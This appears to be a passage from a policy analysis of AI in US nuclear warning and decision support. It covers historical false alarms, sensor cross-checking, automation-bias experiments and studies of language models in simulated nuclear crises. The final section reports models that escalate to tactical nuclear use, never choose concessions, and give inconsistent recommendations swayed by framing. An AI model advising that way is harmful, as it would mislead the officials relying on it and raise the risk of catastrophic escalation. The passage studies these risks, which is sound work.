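In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson argues that human commanders may find it harder to control a conflict as AI speeds up each side's reactions. He expects AI decision support to be "fundamentally destabilizing" if it replaces human critical thinking and intuition. His argument is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tested whether a rival's faster systems would cancel out any extra time AI gave the United States.

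Whether AI would give a president more time probably depends on the kind of crisis. Once missiles are in flight, the other side's AI cannot make them arrive sooner, so the president keeps any time that American staff save. In a crisis where each side responds to the other's moves, a rival can cancel that gain by responding faster. Suppose each side normally responds within 12 hours, and American staff work takes eight of them, leaving the president four. If AI cuts the staff work to two hours, the president has ten. But if Russia starts responding in six hours and American leaders feel they must keep up, the president is back to four.

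Washington would not have to keep up. It could take longer to decide if the dispute were over the wording of a statement, but it would have less choice if Russian troops were advancing while it deliberated.

Better intelligence could also leave all sides with less time to decide. Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that improving AI will make leaders overconfident, for example by persuading them that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. An enemy who expected a first strike would have a reason to launch early. AI could therefore speed up an American president's briefing on an attack while making an attack more likely.

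### What went wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Ambiguous warnings used to be common. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, about one every five days, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Officers resolved nearly all of these at the lowest of three levels. Only four warnings in 1979 and 1980 reached the second level, which brings in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. None had ever reached the third, which brings in the president.

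| Alarm | What failed | How long it lasted | Why people doubted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 November 1979 | A training tape simulating a large Soviet attack ran on a NORAD computer | Reportedly about six minutes | Neither satellites nor radars showed an attack, and tensions were low |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted NORAD's messages to other command posts | Officers rejected the data within minutes, though false readings kept returning | The sensors showed nothing, the pattern made no sense, and the command posts saw different attacks |
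| 6 June 1980 | The same chip failed again while NORAD was looking for the fault | NORAD dismissed it within minutes, though false readings continued | The displays fed directly by the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported American launches, reportedly because of sunlight on high clouds | The duty officer reportedly decided in about five minutes | He had a "funny feeling", and the attack seemed too small |

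The 1979 tape looked realistic, as Herbert Lin has stressed, so its content gave little sign that the alert was false. Staff checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the satellites showed no missiles either and that the military cancelled the alert.

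One false alarm from this period nearly reached the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how officials woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. He was about to call Carter when he learned that the report was false. The archive dates the call to November 1979, while other accounts place it in June 1980. A faster warning system would have given Carter several extra minutes to consider a false report.

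The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. A display there showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said it had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command centre next received a report of submarine-launched missiles, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

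The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. A declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive mentions sudden missile counts such as 200 and 2,000.

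Officers doubted the June warning because the data made no sense, differed between command posts, and didn't match the sensors, which showed nothing. The first two signs appeared because a broken chip was producing random errors. A language model that misread a report would probably describe a plausible attack, and every command post that received its summary would see the same one. Officers would then have only the sensors to give them reason for doubt.

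They could use that reason in 1980 because the satellites and the main submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. An AI summary might be easier to read than the direct data, but if it replaced that data, officers could no longer make the comparison.

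The repairs also show what automation can do well. They included a standard error-checking code that detects when a message has changed on its way through the system. AI might find subtler faults, and Agahi suggests using it to look for unusual sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. In June 1980 that could have saved staff time when they most needed it. NORAD had to recreate the fault three days later to find it, and when it did, bomber crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing false data might respond badly to a real attack that followed.

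The problems went beyond the chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, from 1981, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring. In 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown was relying on people to catch such errors. He told Carter to expect misleading signals from the automated equipment but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step because of them, according to a memo quoted by Time.

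In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a missile alarm to be false, reportedly because a real American first strike would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to launch a counterattack, but this overstates his authority, since his job was to report warnings to his superiors. Unlike in the American cases, the fault was in the satellite detection itself. A direct feed from the same satellites would have repeated the error, so only a different kind of sensor could have shown whether the alarm was real.

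### Why warning needs two kinds of sensor

Warning staff check data from infrared satellites against data from radars, an arrangement the Pentagon calls "dual phenomenology", because what causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor rarely causes one in the other. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but there would be no object climbing into space for a radar to track. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon produced a false missile warning when it detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The rocket body was no longer burning fuel, so it had no exhaust for a satellite to detect.

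Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but confirming the warning takes time because the northern radars pick up land-based missiles several minutes later. Anyone who promises a president both the fastest possible warning and a confirmed one has to explain what happens in those minutes.

AI could make each sensor more reliable. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Another program might compare a suspicious heat signature with those of earlier launches. Software like this could have helped in 1983 if its developers had given it enough examples of sunlit cloud.

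Combining the sensors is riskier, because one model could introduce the same error into the data from both. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, plans to bring satellite, radar and intelligence data together and find connections that analysts might miss. The combined picture could be very useful if it appeared beside the separate ones instead of replacing them.

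### What a second alarm is worth

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions with no attack.

Over 10 million such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,099 alarms would therefore be real, or about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same result:

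(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

A second sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. Both sensors would therefore report an attack in 108 cases, of which 98, or about 91 per cent, would be real.

| What the president's staff have | Chance that an attack is under way |
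| --- | --- |
| One alarm | About 1 per cent |
| One alarm, while an independent second sensor sees nothing | About 0.01 per cent |
| Two independent alarms | About 91 per cent |
| Two alarms, where the second source repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's errors | About 50 per cent |
| Two alarms, where the second source repeats 1 in 10 of the first one's errors | About 9 per cent |
| Two alarms, where the second is a model that repeats everything the first reports | About 1 per cent |

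In the last row the second alarm adds nothing, although a briefer could truthfully say that two systems had reported an attack. If the second source repeats even one in 100 of the first one's mistakes, the chance of a real attack falls from 91 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Better software still helps, though far less than an independent second sensor does. If AI cut the first sensor's false alarms to a tenth, the chance that a single alarm meant an attack would rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent.

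The starting estimate matters too. Staff were sceptical in 1979 partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. In a crisis, they might reasonably put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 before any alarm, and one alarm would then raise it to about 50 per cent. But the crisis might seem that serious only because a model had mistranslated an intercepted message, which is one of the indirect pathways Shanahan describes. The mistranslation would then make the same false alarm look 50 times more likely to be real, even though the warning system was working exactly as before.

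### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Everything so far assumes that someone will notice when the software is wrong. Kahn and colleagues tested this with military subjects, which few researchers have done. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each of a series of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

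In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 per cent.

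This result supports the view that training can reduce automation bias, but it does not prove that training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, surveyed 9,000 adults in the same nine countries and suggests that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. A short introductory course might therefore make automation bias worse.

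Rejecting correct advice could be just as dangerous in a warning centre. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew overruled it and shot the aircraft down. Hays used the same disaster to warn against speed. Both lessons may be right, since a hurried crew can trust a machine too much or too little. The cadets' high rejection rate is hard to interpret because someone who ignores good advice may be confident in their own answer.

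The experiment probably understates how strong automation bias would be with an accurate warning system. The cadets' adviser was often wrong, which gave them reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues note earlier findings that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. If a warning model is right 9,999 times in 10,000, its crew will get almost no practice at disagreeing with it. Johnson adds that people tend to put less effort into a monitoring task when they share it with a machine, though he also cites evidence that specific training on automation bias prevents some mistakes.

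The cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The researchers assigned these labels at random, so "tested" advice was no more likely to be right. STRATCOM's crews might react in the same way to a certificate that covered a model's performance in peacetime but not in a crisis.

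The study did not test whether people fail to act when the software stays silent, an error that matters a great deal in missile warning. It also does not show how crews at STRATCOM or NORAD would behave. They are trained professionals who work in teams and can telephone a radar site, so they might do better than students looking at pictures of aircraft. But they might do worse if they were exhausted and believed that their families were about to die. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that time pressure and the loss of skills to automation would strengthen people's existing bias towards aggressive choices. The crisis games described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* had more experienced players, all with at least ten years in national security, but those games varied what players knew about a rival's AI and did not test whether they would catch a false warning.

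### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If a language model drafted options or forecasts for a president, its tendencies would matter as well as its accuracy. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, summarised in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. Those models are long out of date, and two studies from 2026 used newer ones.

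Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This is apparently the source of the figure that Robert Peters quotes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, a rule that simulated accidents turned a smaller nuclear action into all-out war.

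In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those without a deadline and in all of those with one. If a model drafting options for a president behaved this way, its advice would be most aggressive when the president had the least time to check it. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The scoring also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the stronger action generally gained territory.

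*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far more restraint. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put each version to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

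The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers appear to. Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each decision, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably arises because advising a country on one decision differs from trying to beat an opponent.

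The larger study's more troubling result for a president's staff is that the models were inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A planner who asked once might put a nuclear threat on the president's list, while a colleague who asked the same question a minute later might leave it off. Asking many times would expose the disagreement, but it would not show which answer was better. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious either, since Gemini was the most consistent on these prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

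The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by up to 8.3 percentage points when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Staff could therefore influence the advice unintentionally through how they describe the crisis.

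Neither study had human experts face the same choices, so neither can show whether generals would be calmer or more consistent than the models. The results are also weak evidence about any classified system, because STRATCOM might use a different model, give it secret intelligence and fixed instructions, and have planners review every answer. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model set up with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the ones they tested and needs its own evaluation. STRATCOM does not appear to have published such an evaluation.
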